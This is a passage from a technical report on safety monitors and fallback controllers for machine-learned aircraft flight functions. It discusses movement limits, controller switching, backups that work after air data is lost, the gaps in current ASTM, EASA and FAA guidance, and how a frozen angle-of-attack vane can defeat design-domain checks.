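Slow action gives the pilots or a monitor time to respond, and is enough protection against a brief sensor spike. A lasting fault also requires a limit on the total movement, because a system can repeat its commands, as the original MCAS did. The last row shows that these limits weaken the response to a real stall as much as the response to a false one. They are therefore better suited to a learned function that saves fuel or improves comfort than to one that has to prevent a stall. For stall protection, a designer would need better evidence that the angle-of-attack reading is correct before allowing a large movement.

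Switching controllers can also disturb the aircraft. A Simplex design replaces one controller with another at once, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, whereas some other designs adjust the command gradually. ASTM requires the designer to prevent harmful jumps during the switch.

The most convincing response is a backup that does not need the lost data. The aeroplane in Sinha and colleagues' work can brake without knowing where it is on the runway, using only its speed from internal sensors. Once stopped, it stays safe without the camera. This works only if the monitor triggers while there is still room to stop.

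An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, so the nearest equivalent is to hold a safe pitch attitude and thrust using inertial and engine data. Airbus's newer automation can do this when it has lost all its air data. This gives the crew time but does not land the aeroplane. The fallback that worked near Pamplona was even simpler, a control law without the protection.

### What standards and regulators ask for

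The 2021 edition of ASTM's standard, which ASTM lists as active, requires designers to measure the delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery, and to use the system only within its coverage. It also recommends an acceptable rate of false alarms but sets no figure. Monitors "may" use different methods and inputs, so the standard allows dissimilar sensors but does not require them. This is a significant gap for the kind of fault that froze the Airbus vanes.

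Neither EASA's guidance on monitoring and the operational design domain nor the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is binding. EASA's November 2025 proposal was only a first step towards a binding rule. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning in aviation.

A monitor that checks the design domain can stop a learned function from operating in conditions its developers excluded, but the check relies on sensor measurements. If an angle-of-attack vane freezes at an ordinary angle, its reading will pass the check even when the true angle is outside the domain. To enforce the domain during such a fault, the monitor needs an estimate of angle of attack that does not come from the vanes.
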